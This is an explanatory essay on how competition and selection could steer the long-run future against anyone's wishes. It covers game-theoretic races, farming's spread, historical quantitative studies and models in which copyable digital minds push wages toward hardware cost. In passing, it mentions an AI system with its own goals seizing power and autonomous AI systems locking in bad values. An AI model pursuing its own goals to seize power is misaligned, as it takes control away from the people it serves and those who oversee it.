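# How competition could lead the long-run future where nobody wants it to go: digital minds and space settlement

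## What it means for competition to decide the future

Economic and military competition can change how people live in ways that none of the competitors wanted. Each competitor adopts a practice because rivals who adopted it first would outgrow or defeat it. Once they have all adopted it, they live with the consequences without any advantage over each other. Overfishing and arms races are familiar examples. Since the late 1990s, a small group of writers has asked whether the same pattern could determine the very long-run future, especially once minds can run as software and settlers leave for other stars.

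### Two states and a safeguard

Suppose two states of equal size each have a costly safeguard, such as a rule that new industrial technologies must pass years of safety tests. If both keep the rule, each economy grows 3% a year. If only one drops it, that state grows 4% because its firms move faster and take the other's markets, while the other state grows 1%. If both drop it, neither gains on the other, and accidents hold both economies to 2% growth.

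| | State B keeps the safeguard | State B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the safeguard** | A 3%, B 3% | A 1%, B 4% |
| **State A drops it** | A 4%, B 1% | A 2%, B 2% |

If A's leaders expect B to keep the rule, A will grow 3% by keeping it too and 4% by dropping it. If they expect B to drop it, A will grow 1% by keeping it and 2% by dropping it. Dropping the rule adds a point to A's growth in both cases. B's leaders face the same choice, so both states drop the rule and grow 2% when they could have grown 3%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises here because dropping the rule also takes two points from the neighbour's growth, and each government considers only its own.

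If A keeps the safeguard on principle and B does not, the safeguard still covers a shrinking share of their combined economy. B's economy is about 4.3 times the size of A's after 50 years and nearly 19 times after 100, which leaves A with about 5% of the total. A's values have not changed, but they now guide very little of what happens. This is selection, in which types that grow or survive better become a larger share of the whole, whether or not anyone intends it. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist at Google DeepMind, described the same two outcomes in an interview with 80,000 Hours: pressure from the group with the new advantage either forces the others to adopt it or leads them to lose their resources.

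The other way competition can decide the future is through a race to the bottom, in which competitors give up, one after another, something they all value, because keeping it would make them fall behind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes this from selection, which rewards the least scrupulous actors. In a race to the bottom, scrupulous actors lower their own standards to keep up. The contest to build AI that matches people in all areas may be a present-day example. In a formal model of that contest described by UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter.

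In *AI Governance*, a chapter for an Oxford handbook, Dafoe (2022) uses a model from auction theory to examine how far such a race would go. Two rivals bid up the level of risk until one gives way. On textbook assumptions, each side's expected bid is a third of the prize's expected value. If leaders think winning would improve on the present by as much as nuclear war would worsen it, the model implies they should be willing to race up to a 33% chance of nuclear war. Rational rivals would therefore stop well short of a full race to the bottom, but at a level of risk that is still appalling. Dafoe thinks real races could go further, since leaders may be overconfident, care about winning for its own sake, or be unable to see how much risk the other side is taking.

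The two-state table is greatly simplified, since its governments choose only once and cannot make binding promises. States that can monitor each other and retaliate may keep a safeguard for a long time. If an authority could fine any defector more than one point of growth, each state would do better to keep the rule.

### What counts as an evolutionary future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, calls the large-scale version an evolutionary future, one in which competition carries the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". His historical model is the spread of farming, which in his view won because farmers could outfight foragers. To qualify, the world has to differ persistently and significantly from what the dominant actors would have made of it if they could have chosen before the competition began.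 A lost percentage point of economic growth would not be enough.

An evolutionary future can be a good one. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, Assadi allowed that farming might have been the better life, in which case a process nobody chose would have produced something people would have chosen. He said he is interested in whether anyone had the possibility of choosing. This doesn't quite match his written definition, which depends on what people would have picked. He is consistent, though, that the judgement belongs to the people who come before. Those who live in an evolutionary future will probably find it reasonable, since most arrangements work better when the people in them like them, but their approval doesn't show whether their ancestors would have agreed.

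Assadi excludes compromises between the powerful, even those that leave every party dissatisfied, because he counts any path the dominant actors might have bargained their way to as chosen. He also excludes competition that someone set up for a purpose, as when firms compete for customers or politicians for votes under rules meant to produce that contest. Near-term extinction from nuclear war or a pandemic could also result from a failure to act together, but his term covers only futures in which civilisation survives and uncontrolled competition continues.

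Because the test refers to dominant actors, a bargain among three great powers would still count as humanity choosing its future even if most people hated it. The concept concerns whether anyone was steering the future, which is a separate question from whether the outcome was just.

Assadi names three forms that such a future can take, and the two states can illustrate each:

- What the actors prefer may change. A generation that grew up without the safeguard may stop seeing the point of it.
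- The type of actor that dominates may change, as when the state that dropped the rule ends up with 95% of the combined economy.
- Side effects on others may be large enough to do the damage by themselves. Both states can go on valuing safety, and both can go on losing two points of growth a year to what the other does.

The results of competition do not always last. Farming civilisations displaced foragers, then changed beyond recognition when industry arrived. Assadi sees two ways a world nobody chose could become permanent. First, technology could eventually stop changing. If the laws of nature are fixed, there is probably a best way to do most kinds of task, and progress slows as people approach it. Once new inventions no longer change which practices work best, those that are winning may keep winning indefinitely. Second, competition could change values before anyone stops it. People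 may later form a world government or find some other way to take charge, but competition will already have shaped what they want. The second route seems more troubling because it undermines the natural plan of letting competition continue for now and deciding later.

### Value erosion

An unchosen future could also be a loss, which Dafoe (2020) called value erosion in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title as the later chapter. He began with a common worry that AI developers in a race will cut corners on safety. He argued that the same incentive applies to any human value that a competitor can trade for performance, and suggested that privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly might be at risk today. In the long run, he feared the spread of countries, companies or autonomous AI systems that lock in bad values, making them very hard to change. The 2022 chapter adds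 an example of this reasoning from talking points prepared for Congress, in which Mark Zuckerberg planned to answer calls to break up Facebook by warning that a break-up would strengthen Chinese companies.

Assadi uses "value erosion" in a stricter sense, to mean the lasting loss, through competition, of much of the value the future could have had. An evolutionary future counts as value erosion only if it falls far short of what was possible, though it need not be miserable. Assadi gives two reasons to take this possibility seriously: the best futures may be many times better than merely good ones, and fitness and goodness are different properties, so it would be strange if they were perfectly correlated. Both premises are plausible, but they leave open how large the loss would be. Assadi is also comparing competition with an ideal. If people did get to choose the future, they might choose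 something mediocre, as Assadi himself says in the interview, and competition would not have caused that shortfall.

Extinction leaves nobody to make the future good, whereas under value erosion there may be more inhabitants than ever, and more capable ones. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes life continuing to grow more complex while everything people care about disappears from it. If a dictator or an AI system with its own goals seizes power, somebody's aims shape what follows, and opponents at least know whom to resist. Nobody directs value erosion. Dafoe compares it to the combustion engine, which brought urban sprawl, blitzkrieg and climate change without any one person or group to blame and without an obvious last moment at which someone could have stepped in. Gradual loss may be easier to notice and manage than a sudden catastrophe, as Dafoe grants in the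 chapter, but it may also never cause enough alarm for anyone to act in time.

### Digital minds and singletons

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software, such as an AI system or an emulation of a particular human brain. The economist Robin Hanson calls the emulation an "em". Bostrom describes how engineers might make one. They would freeze the brain, slice it and scan the slices at high resolution. Software would then use the scans to map the neurons and the strength of each connection between them, and a large enough computer would run the network using models of how its parts behave.

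Anyone with the hardware could copy or edit a digital mind like any other program. Selection could therefore act much faster on digital minds than on humans. Human generations take decades, but a useful variant of a digital mind could be running in a million copies as soon as there were enough computers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that nobody yet knows what would make software conscious. The argument about competition does not depend on the answer, because digital minds would work, bargain and multiply in either case. But which variants spread could matter a great deal. In one of Bostrom's two scenarios consciousness disappears, and in the other only joyless work remains.

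Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with only one independent decision-making power at the highest level. A world government would be one, but a singleton need not be a government, as long as no rival stands outside it. If the two states had belonged to a singleton, it could have imposed the fine that keeps the safeguard in place. Bostrom claims that if evolution's default course leads somewhere terrible, only a singleton could prevent that. He sees no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that it does. A singleton would make it possible to choose the future, though it might choose badly. Assadi adds two other possible safeguards: strong coordination among many powers, and a state of technology in which holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it.

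### How the idea developed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models waves of settlers moving between stars. Hanson credits the starting point to Carl Feynman's remark that a selection effect might determine how settlers at the frontier behave in the long run. He shows that, given enough time and variety, one can predict what the leading settlers do without knowing what the first ones wanted.

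In 2004, Bostrom argued against what he called the Panglossian view, that evolution's record so far gives good grounds for trusting where it leads next. Part of his reply was that even if life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it arose, before anyone there could reflect on its past, everyone who did reflect would look back on a history of success. He also argued that a trend that was robust in the past could still end.

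Scott Alexander's blog essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. It takes the name of a devouring god from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* and applies it to every trap in which competitors sacrifice some other value to gain an edge. The essay treats such traps as a general human condition, with capitalism as one case among many, and ends by hoping for a "Gardener", a power that would optimise for human values. The blog Nintil replied that Alexander had assumed complete selfishness, and that assuming 95% selfishness instead would change the outlook. In the two-state example, however, a government that gave its neighbour's growth a twentieth of the weight of its own would still drop the safeguard, because it would gain one point and count the neighbour's loss of two points as only a tenth of a point. To keep the safeguard, it would have to give the neighbour's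 growth more than half the weight of its own. Small amounts of goodwill have more effect where rivals meet repeatedly and can repay restraint.

Dafoe's 2020 essay brought the argument into AI governance, alongside more familiar worries about accidents and misuse. Assadi's paper then supplied the definition and a way to estimate the odds. Some lists date that paper to 2025, but it was circulating by mid-2023. It is described as recent in the Hear This Idea interview about it, where Assadi also mentions in passing a rebellion in Russia, which fits the Wagner mutiny of June 2023. Its newest references are also from 2023.

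In March 2025 *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* listed "new competitive pressures" among the challenges that very fast AI progress would bring. The entry starts with races to the bottom and value erosion, then adds two newer items: technology that makes blackmail easier, which favours groups reckless enough to carry out their threats, and AI strategists that help power-seekers play their opponents off against one another. "Value erosion" now mainly means that people voluntarily hand over governments, cultures and economies to more competent AI systems, one step at a time, with competition ensuring that this happens whether or not it leaves them better off. The entry also names a counterweight, AI negotiators that could broker deals between rivals and then forget the secrets they learned.

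## How competition spreads ways of life that few would choose

If a safeguard slows economic growth, a state that keeps it while its rival drops it ends up with a small share of their combined economy. The same happens to the slower-growing of any two types, whether they are firms, families, religions or ways of getting food. Even a very small difference in growth rates is enough if it lasts.

### The arithmetic of selection

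Suppose that type 1 grows at a continuous rate g1 and type 2 at a rate g2. If R(0) is the ratio of type 1 to type 2 at the start, then after a time t the ratio is

R(t) = R(0) × exp((g1 − g2)t)

How fast the ratio between the two types changes depends only on the gap between their growth rates, whether both are growing or both are dying out.

A gap in growth rates of 0.1 percentage points a year changes the ratio of type 1 to the rest by about 7% over a seventy-year life, which hardly anyone would notice. If type 1 goes from 1 in every 1,000 to 999 in every 1,000, the ratio rises from 1:999 to 999:1, a factor of 999², or nearly a million. The natural logarithm of that factor is about 13.8, and dividing by 0.001 gives about 13,800 years. If the same gap applied per day, as it might among digital workers that copy themselves, the same change would take about 13,800 days, or 38 years.

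| Type 1's share of the total | Gap of 0.1 points a year | Gap of 0.1 points a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | start | start |
| 1% | 2,300 years | 6 years |
| 10% | 4,700 years | 13 years |
| 50% | 6,900 years | 19 years |
| 90% | 9,100 years | 25 years |
| 99.9% | 13,800 years | 38 years |

Type 1 makes up less than a tenth of the whole for the first third of the period, so an observer could reasonably dismiss it as a fringe. If it started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, it would still take over, but 6,900 years later.

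Selection of this kind requires a population with more than one type and traits that pass from one generation to the next. If the children of frugal parents spend as freely as everyone else, the family's gains soon disappear. The same type must also keep its advantage long enough to spread, and nobody must be able to stop the process, as a government could by taxing the faster type until the gap closed. People's opinion of the winning type matters only if they have the power to act on it. The formula also assumes that the gap stays the same however common type 1 becomes. If the advantage shrinks as the type spreads, which is one form of what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, the two types can coexist.

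### Conquest, imitation and growth

Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" critically, to mean the view that technology drives history whatever people decide. Dafoe defends a version he calls military–economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition drives history by limiting which combinations of technology and institutions can last.

Suppose one kingdom works out how to tax its peasants efficiently and pay a standing army. It conquers its neighbour and imposes the same tax system there. Rulers further off fear the same fate, so they set up tax offices of their own, although their nobles hate the idea. A kingdom behind mountains may be safe from attack, but it still falls behind if the others spend their revenue on roads and harbours and draw its merchants away. Efficient taxation therefore spreads through conquest, through imitation under threat and through faster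 growth. The imitators do choose to adopt it, but only because the alternative is invasion.

Dafoe argues that determinists and their critics can both be right because they tend to look at different scales. On a small scale, people have real choices. A parliament may reject a railway for local, muddled or high-minded reasons, and its vote settles the matter for years. But across a continent over a century, most countries that refused railways later changed their minds or lost influence to countries that accepted them. Dafoe treats his theory as one case of a broader theory in which various pressures select among social and technical arrangements. That broader theory can also include accounts that stress social choice.

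A theory like this can easily become circular. If practices are called adaptive just because they lasted, no historical evidence could count against the theory. To test it, researchers have to measure competitive pressure separately from which practices lasted.

Economists describe a version without armies, in which markets select among savers and investors. If two families both earn 5% a year on their wealth, but one spends 4% of it and the other 3.9%, the second family's wealth grows 0.1 percentage points faster each year, and the table above shows their shares of the total. A family that spent nothing would outgrow both. In 1990, Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart made a related argument about a Malthusian economy, where population grows until resources limit it. Over many generations, the families that remain are those whose tastes for work and saving let them support the most descendants.

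Lawrence Blume and David Easley found in 1992 that, among investors who save at the same rate, those whose wealth has the highest compound growth end up owning the market. These need not be the investors with the highest expected return. Suppose a coin toss decides each year whether money in a venture grows by 60% or falls by half. The venture gains 5% a year on average. But an investor who puts in everything each year turns 100 into 160 after a good year and then into 80 after a bad one, while one who puts in a sixth of her wealth each year turns 100 into 110 and then into nearly 101. After enough tosses, the first investor almost certainly has next to nothing.

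Blume and Easley also showed that investors who rationally pursue their own preferences can lose their whole share of the market, while less rational investors survive because their habits happen to suit it. The market rewards growth in wealth, but people want wealth for the sake of other things.

### Farming

Farming is the standard example of a way of life that displaced others without being better for those who lived it. In Assadi's description, which closely fits Dafoe's account, farmers could get more food from a given area than foragers could, so their communities grew larger. When growing populations led the two groups to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed. Assadi calls this a plausible reading of work such as a 1991 study by Robert Sokal and colleagues, which linked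 genetic patterns in Europe to the spread of agriculture.

Early farmers were also more malnourished and more diseased than foragers. Assadi bases this on surveys by the anthropologists Clark Spencer Larsen and Patricia Lambert. Jared Diamond called the switch to farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi argues that it can't have been a mistake, since nobody chose it. Foragers could not coordinate across the world, and if they could have, he thinks most would probably have voted to keep their way of life.

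People can end up with a way of life few would choose through a series of sensible decisions. A valley might feed 100 people by foraging or 1,000 by farming. After a bad year, a few families plant some grain. More of their children survive, and those children need the grain. Once 1,000 people live in the valley, a return to foraging would require 900 of them to leave or starve. If the people of the next valley foresee this and keep their numbers down, they will have a neighbour ten times their size.

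People turned to farming and village life independently in about a dozen regions of the Old and New Worlds, according to *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*. Rapid population growth followed in many of these regions, and in most societies wealth became more unequal as people relied more on producing food. Because this happened so many times, there is good reason to doubt that the outcome depended on any one people's decision. But the episodes were not fully independent, since they all came after the climate stabilised at the end of the last Ice Age.

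The same process then continued among farmers. *Spread of the cycles* notes that agricultural states had an estimated three times the population density of farming regions without states. Higher yields helped support armies, which gave farming states an edge over less productive farmers, and larger states an edge over smaller ones.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow give a different account in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They point out that in the Fertile Crescent some 3,000 years passed between the first cultivation of wild cereals and full domestication. For much of that time, people grew crops on the side without committing to farming as a way of life. Some communities gave up cereals. In Britain, around 3300 BCE, people largely went back to gathering hazelnuts, though they kept their cattle and pigs. On this reading, early cultivators were experimenting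 and often decided not to go further.

The slow pace is compatible with selection, since a type that grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest would go from 0.1% of the population to only 2% in 3,000 years. It is equally compatible with people trying things out and dropping them. If Britons could abandon cereals for centuries without more committed farmers overrunning them, the pressure on them must have been weak and their preferences must have mattered a good deal. Graeber and Wengrow's account has more trouble explaining why the places where people could turn farming down kept shrinking until hardly any were left.

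*The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* describes many societies that shrank or became simpler because they failed to develop institutions for controlling a larger area or adapting to new conditions, and some that expanded and collapsed several times. Increases in complexity still appear to be more common than decreases, as one would expect from a persistent pressure toward complexity.

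### Weapons and states over ten thousand years

A few researchers have tried to measure that pressure. In *Rise of the war machines*, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) examined what predicts the spread of military technology. They used Seshat, a databank of coded historical and archaeological evidence, to study 373 past societies that at some time occupied one of 35 areas around the world, each about 100 kilometres across. They recorded which of 46 military technologies each society had, from types of metal to types of fortification, and combined these into a score. They then tested which conditions in one century predicted the score in the next.

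World population was a strong predictor, as were closeness to the Silk Routes, which carried goods and ideas across Eurasia, and the arrival of iron and cavalry. Productive farming also helped, although that result did not hold in every check. Together these four factors accounted for about 72% of the variation, even without using a region's earlier score. The size of a society's own population and territory and the sophistication of its government made no detectable difference.

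The weapons a society had depended mainly on when it existed and its contacts with other societies, and very little on how it ran its affairs, which fits Dafoe's theory well. But Turchin and colleagues could not tell how often latecomers had adopted the weapons of leading societies and how often the leaders had taken over the latecomers. They also stress that prediction from one century to the next does not prove causation, since an unmeasured factor could have caused both the predictor and the outcome.

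In a second test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 factors that earlier scholars thought might have made societies larger and more complex, including irrigation, trade, class divisions and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing. It tested more than 100,000 combinations of these factors. The spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest support. Military technology in general also predicted growth in a society's scale, levels of hierarchy and specialised government, as did the productivity and age of its farming. The other factors had weak or inconsistent effects.

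Better weapons predicted larger states a century later, but the reverse was not true. If states had armed themselves simply because they had grown rich and well organised, their size should also have predicted better weapons.

The weak point is that the second test uses military technology as a stand-in for the intensity of war. Turchin and colleagues argue that people invest in expensive armour and defences when their neighbours threaten them, and they report a correlation of more than 0.9 between military technology and a separate measure of how severe warfare was. Still, a region with many skilled metalworkers might have had both fine armour and a capable state without unusually heavy fighting.

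Much of this evidence also comes from one source, Seshat. A review of the quantitative study of history, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, lists eight quantitative works on social complexity, and six of them draw on Seshat. If its coders have systematically misjudged some regions or periods, most of the literature shares the error. Outside scrutiny has been limited. Scheidel (2026), in *Toward a New Universal History?*, looked up the latest citations of Turchin's main books and articles and found almost none by historians. Scheidel, himself a historian of the premodern world, regrets this. He doesn't think that llamas do much to explain how the Incas built an enormous empire without iron or cavalry, and he suggests that specialists could help with this case.

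Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, simulated Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In the simulation, farming states expand, conquer one another and sometimes collapse. To match the historical record, Bennett had to add several advances in military and farming efficiency at particular places and times. The model therefore supports the view that conquest and uneven technology would have been enough to produce roughly the states that existed. It can't explain why the advances came where they did, and other mechanisms might produce a similar map.

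None of these researchers measured whether people wanted what they got. In *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin (2025) attributes oppression and inequality to competition between societies, but also institutions that improve welfare and help very large groups cooperate. Few peasants would have chosen to live under an ancient empire, though some of their descendants may be glad of what later developed from it.

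### Two centuries of borrowed technology

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, provide the best modern evidence that states copy foreign technology when they feel threatened. Most countries get most of their new technology from abroad, and established interests usually resist it. Milner and Solstad argue that governments override this resistance when they fear falling behind other states, and that they have more to fear when power is spread evenly. A little extra strength may decide a dispute between near equals, while a state that faces a far stronger opponent will back down whatever it does.

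In their formal model, a government chooses the level of support for a new technology, s, between 0 and 1, that maximises 3V(s) + F(s) + C(s), in simplified notation. F is the technology's effect on firms with a stake in the old one, which lose, and C is its effect on consumers, who gain. V reflects how well the country can expect to do in disputes with other states. It counts three times because the government, the firms and the consumers all suffer if the country loses. As competition between states intensifies, extra strength is worth more to each of them, so the government supports the technology more and even the firms have less reason to oppose it.

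To test this, Milner and Solstad tracked the spread of twenty technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, from 1820 to 2008, using about 82,600 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year. They compared the rate of adoption with an index of how concentrated power was among the world's states, based on population, armed forces, industry and energy use. At the average level of concentration, use per person grew by 4.26% a year. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, it grew by 5.6%, nearly a third faster. Changes in concentration predicted later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. When they left out televisions and cash machines, which are little use in a conflict, the relationship became about 20% stronger.

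The test is less powerful than its number of observations suggests. In each year, every country has the same figure for world concentration, so the main variable takes only 188 values. Milner and Solstad still found the relationship when they repeated the analysis with one worldwide average per year, but successive years resemble each other, so there are fewer than 188 independent observations. Milner and Solstad also acknowledge that it is hard to separate a state's power from its use of technology, though the relationship still held when they removed steel production and energy use from the index.

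Their case study of Swedish railways illustrates the mechanism. For more than 25 years the Swedish parliament rejected state funding for railways, and two attempts to build them with private money failed in the 1840s. Some opponents warned that trains would spread cholera, and large landowners feared the political effects of industry. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, just before a new session of parliament. Johan August Gripenstedt, who later oversaw the financing as finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. Parliament soon agreed to large public investments, and by the early 1870s railway building took almost 15% of government revenue. Speakers had long known that railways could move troops, so the change came from defence seeming more urgent rather than from a new discovery.

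Railways cut freight rates by more than half, and most Swedes probably gained from them, so they are not a good example of a way of life that few would have chosen. Competition overrode a minority with a stake in the old order. But the fear of falling behind would also have pushed Sweden to adopt a technology that most people disliked, provided it made the country stronger.

### Why the present looks free of this pressure

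People in rich countries don't seem to be struggling to survive. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. A country that relaxed its rules could use more energy and lose fewer working hours to illness from pollution, yet the restrictions persist. For centuries, political constitutions and world religions have also kept features that bring no obvious advantage. If competition were as powerful as the farming example suggests, one might expect it to have removed many of these practices by now.

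Suppose restrictions on nuclear power slow a country's growth by 0.1 percentage points a year. By the growth formula, countries without the restrictions would gain about 5% on it over fifty years, which is easy to miss among everything else that affects an economy. The survival since the 1970s of a practice that slightly slows growth therefore tells us very little about whether it could last for 10,000 years.

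Hanson argued in 2009 that this apparent freedom exists because we live in a "dream time", when wealth per person is so far above subsistence that people can keep beliefs and habits that do nothing for their survival or for the number of their descendants. As Assadi sets out the argument, this can't last if there is any limit to the wealth people can draw from a fixed stock of resources. Income that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would multiply by about 10^86, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Once wealth stops growing, population growth could bring incomes back down to subsistence. The modern era would then be a short interval between two Malthusian ages, and people in the second would have little left over for anything that didn't help them compete.

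The doubtful step in this argument is that population growth will return. People in rich countries have mostly had fewer children as they grew wealthier, and they may continue to do so after incomes stop rising. The standard reply is that some groups will not follow the trend. A group that starts as one in a thousand people and grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else would make up half the population in about 350 years. But the group can keep growing that much faster only if its children also have large families, and every child who leaves reduces its advantage. How soon the dream time could end, if it ends at all, depends on how reliably large families pass on their way of life.

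Assadi also draws on Dafoe for a second explanation, that technology has been changing too fast for selection to reach a stable result. A practice that helps societies compete at one level of technology may not have time to spread before the next level changes which practices help. Suppose a tenth of societies have a practice that gives them an extra percentage point of growth a year. After a century their share of the total would be about 23%, and if an invention then reversed the advantage, their share would start to fall. With an advantage of only 0.1 points, they would have reached 11%. If technology eventually stops changing, even a 0.1-point advantage could last for thousands of years and spread the practice almost everywhere.

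Fast technological change may make selection among particular practices hard to see, because none has time to win, while strengthening selection for adopting new technology quickly. States that can do so gain an advantage each time, and because that advantage doesn't reverse when the technology changes, it could build up over many generations of inventions. A country today may be largely free to choose its religion, constitution or energy policy and still find it hard to refuse the next technology its rivals adopt.

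## Digital minds: why cheap copying pushes wages down

Competitors would find it very hard to refuse software that can do a person's job. Since a digital mind can be copied onto any suitable hardware, owners will keep adding copies as long as each one earns more than it costs to run. The copies compete for the same work, so pay falls towards the running cost.

### A job that pays $50 an hour

Suppose 1,000 people do a certain job for $50 an hour each. A digital mind learns to do it equally well, and a copy costs $2 an hour to run, including hardware, electricity and cooling. The first copy makes its owner $48 an hour, so others follow. But they all have to share the same land and energy supply, and each adds less to output than the one before. In this example, pay falls with the square root of the number of workers. If n is the number of workers as a multiple of the original 1,000, then

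pay = $50 / √n

Copying stops when pay reaches $2, which happens when √n = 25 and n = 625. By then the job has 625,000 workers, nearly all of them copies. If the number of workers doubled every month, reaching that total would take a little over nine months.

The table uses the usual economic assumption that pay equals what one more worker adds to output. All amounts are in dollars per hour, and the last two columns give totals for each of the original 1,000 jobs.

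| Workers (n) | Pay | Profit on a copy | Total output | Income of owners of land and other fixed resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 48 | 100 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 23 | 200 | 100 |
| 25 | 10 | 8 | 500 | 250 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 625 | 2 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 |

Output rises 25-fold. Half goes to the owners of land and other resources in fixed supply, and nearly all of the rest pays for hardware and electricity. Chip makers and power companies may earn large profits at first, but if rivals can enter their markets, those profits shrink too, and more of the gain goes to the owners of sites, minerals and energy sources.

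The human workers' pay also falls to $2, since no employer will pay them more than a copy costs. If a person needs $8 an hour to live, wages fall below that when the number of workers has grown only 39-fold. Each time running costs halve after that, pay halves and the number of workers quadruples. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that in a human-only economy, wages can't stay below what people need to survive, because workers would starve and labour would become scarce again. Digital workers could keep the labour supply growing even at wages no human could live on.

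The example depends on competition between owners. A single company that controlled every copy would make the most money by stopping at about 156 times the original workforce, where pay would be $4. With two companies that each choose how many copies to run, pay would fall to about $2.67, and it would approach $2 as more companies entered.

### Hanson's emulation economy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) works through the mechanism for "uploads", his earlier word for ems. He imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who has no strong feelings about whether more people like her should exist. When someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its hardware. If she keeps reasoning this way, she will accept more copies until lawyers' pay falls to the lowest income she thinks worth having.

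Most lawyers might refuse such offers, but if even a few accept and nobody stops them, pay for contract law falls to about the lowest amount any lawyer will take. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs, even though there are more contract lawyers than ever. A large share of the new ones are copies of one person.

Hanson considers two ways the copying could end. Capable uploads might all decide that more copies aren't worth making at the going wage, or wages might fall so low that workers living on any less would be too unproductive to earn even that smaller amount. He expects uploads who are willing to copy themselves to multiply until the reluctance of others no longer limits copying. He doesn't expect uploads to become as poor as possible, though, because those who copy themselves recklessly would run out of money and lose ground to those who invest well.

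Hanson put the idea into a growth model in his 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and other capital, with diminishing returns even if all three grow together. In his main example, the human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. While machine workers are too expensive to build, the economy grows 4.3% a year and wages rise with output per person. Once they are worth building, investors add them until they bring the same return as other computers. Wages then fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years, so a wage of $50 would fall to $2 in a little over nine years. Meanwhile, the economy grows 45% a year.

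The model has two exceptions. If customers insist on being served by real people, so that human labour keeps a 5% share of output, human wages rise along with the economy, though the economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. People can also become much richer without wages if they keep a constant share of the world's capital.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) applied standard economics to a society of emulations. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once engineers have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. The economy might double every few weeks, because factories could produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. Emulations would have little to spare, but they would not have to go hungry or fall ill.

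Hanson told Gizmodo more exactly what the wage has to cover: the hardware, the copy's share of the training cost, and whatever extra reward it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job. If training costs $1 million and 624,000 copies share the bill, each has to repay only $1.60 over its career. Rare skills therefore no longer earn high pay. In a passage quoted in economist Bryan Caplan's review for Econlib, Hanson predicts that em employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than employers do today, since lawyers would no longer cost more.

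Caplan called the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but agreed that it would finally apply once people could copy minds like software. He complained that Hanson gave too little attention to the biological humans who would read the book. In a 2016 blog review titled *The Age of Em*, Bayesian Investor asked whether em wages would be 1% or 50% above subsistence, a large difference for the ems, and thought Hanson was hinting at 50%. In the $50 example, if pay were four times higher, at $8 an hour instead of $2, copying would stop after a 39-fold increase.

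*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) extended the argument from emulations to digital minds of any design. As long as a digital mind's work pays for new hardware, the population of digital minds can grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population could in centuries. If this continues until wages equal the cost of adding one more mind, scarce natural resources could push wages down to the cost of keeping a machine running. That might be too little for humans to live on, and too little to sustain older digital minds that need more hardware to do the same work. Owners could delete those minds and replace them with the newest version.

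### What recent growth models say about wages

Many economists now model AI that can do most or all human work. They generally expect labour's share of income to fall, but wages could still rise if output grows fast enough. Their predictions about wages differ mainly because they make different assumptions about which resources are scarce and how well machines can replace people.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. In a competitive market, a worker then earns no more than the value of the compute needed to replace her. As compute grows, labour's share of income approaches zero. A few billion human brains, at up to 10^18 operations a second each, together perform fewer than 10^28 operations a second, while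 Restrepo cites an estimate that total compute could eventually reach 10^54.

Yet total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. To prove this, Restrepo imagines moving a small group of workers to a zone without AI, where they could produce as much as they did before. If they earned less than that in the wider economy, moving them would increase total output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as it can, so they can't be earning less.

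In the $50 example, however, the zone would need land and energy, and the owners of copies would bid for both. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails when other resources are scarce, although he expects AGI to help expand their supply. Even then, wages and rents together would rise in his model, as they do in the example, from $100 to $1,252 for each original worker. But the guarantee would no longer hold for people who own nothing and live on their wages.

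Epoch AI's model includes a fixed resource from the start. Output is proportional to L^a × K^b × W^c, where L is labour, K is capital and W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. If labour and capital both double while land stays fixed, wages fall by a factor of 2^c. With c at 0.5, a fall from $50 to $2 takes the same 625-fold increase as in the example above. With c at 0.1, it takes roughly a 95-trillion-fold increase. So the argument could be right about the direction of wages but a poor guide to this century if land and energy matter only slightly to production or if technology keeps improving.

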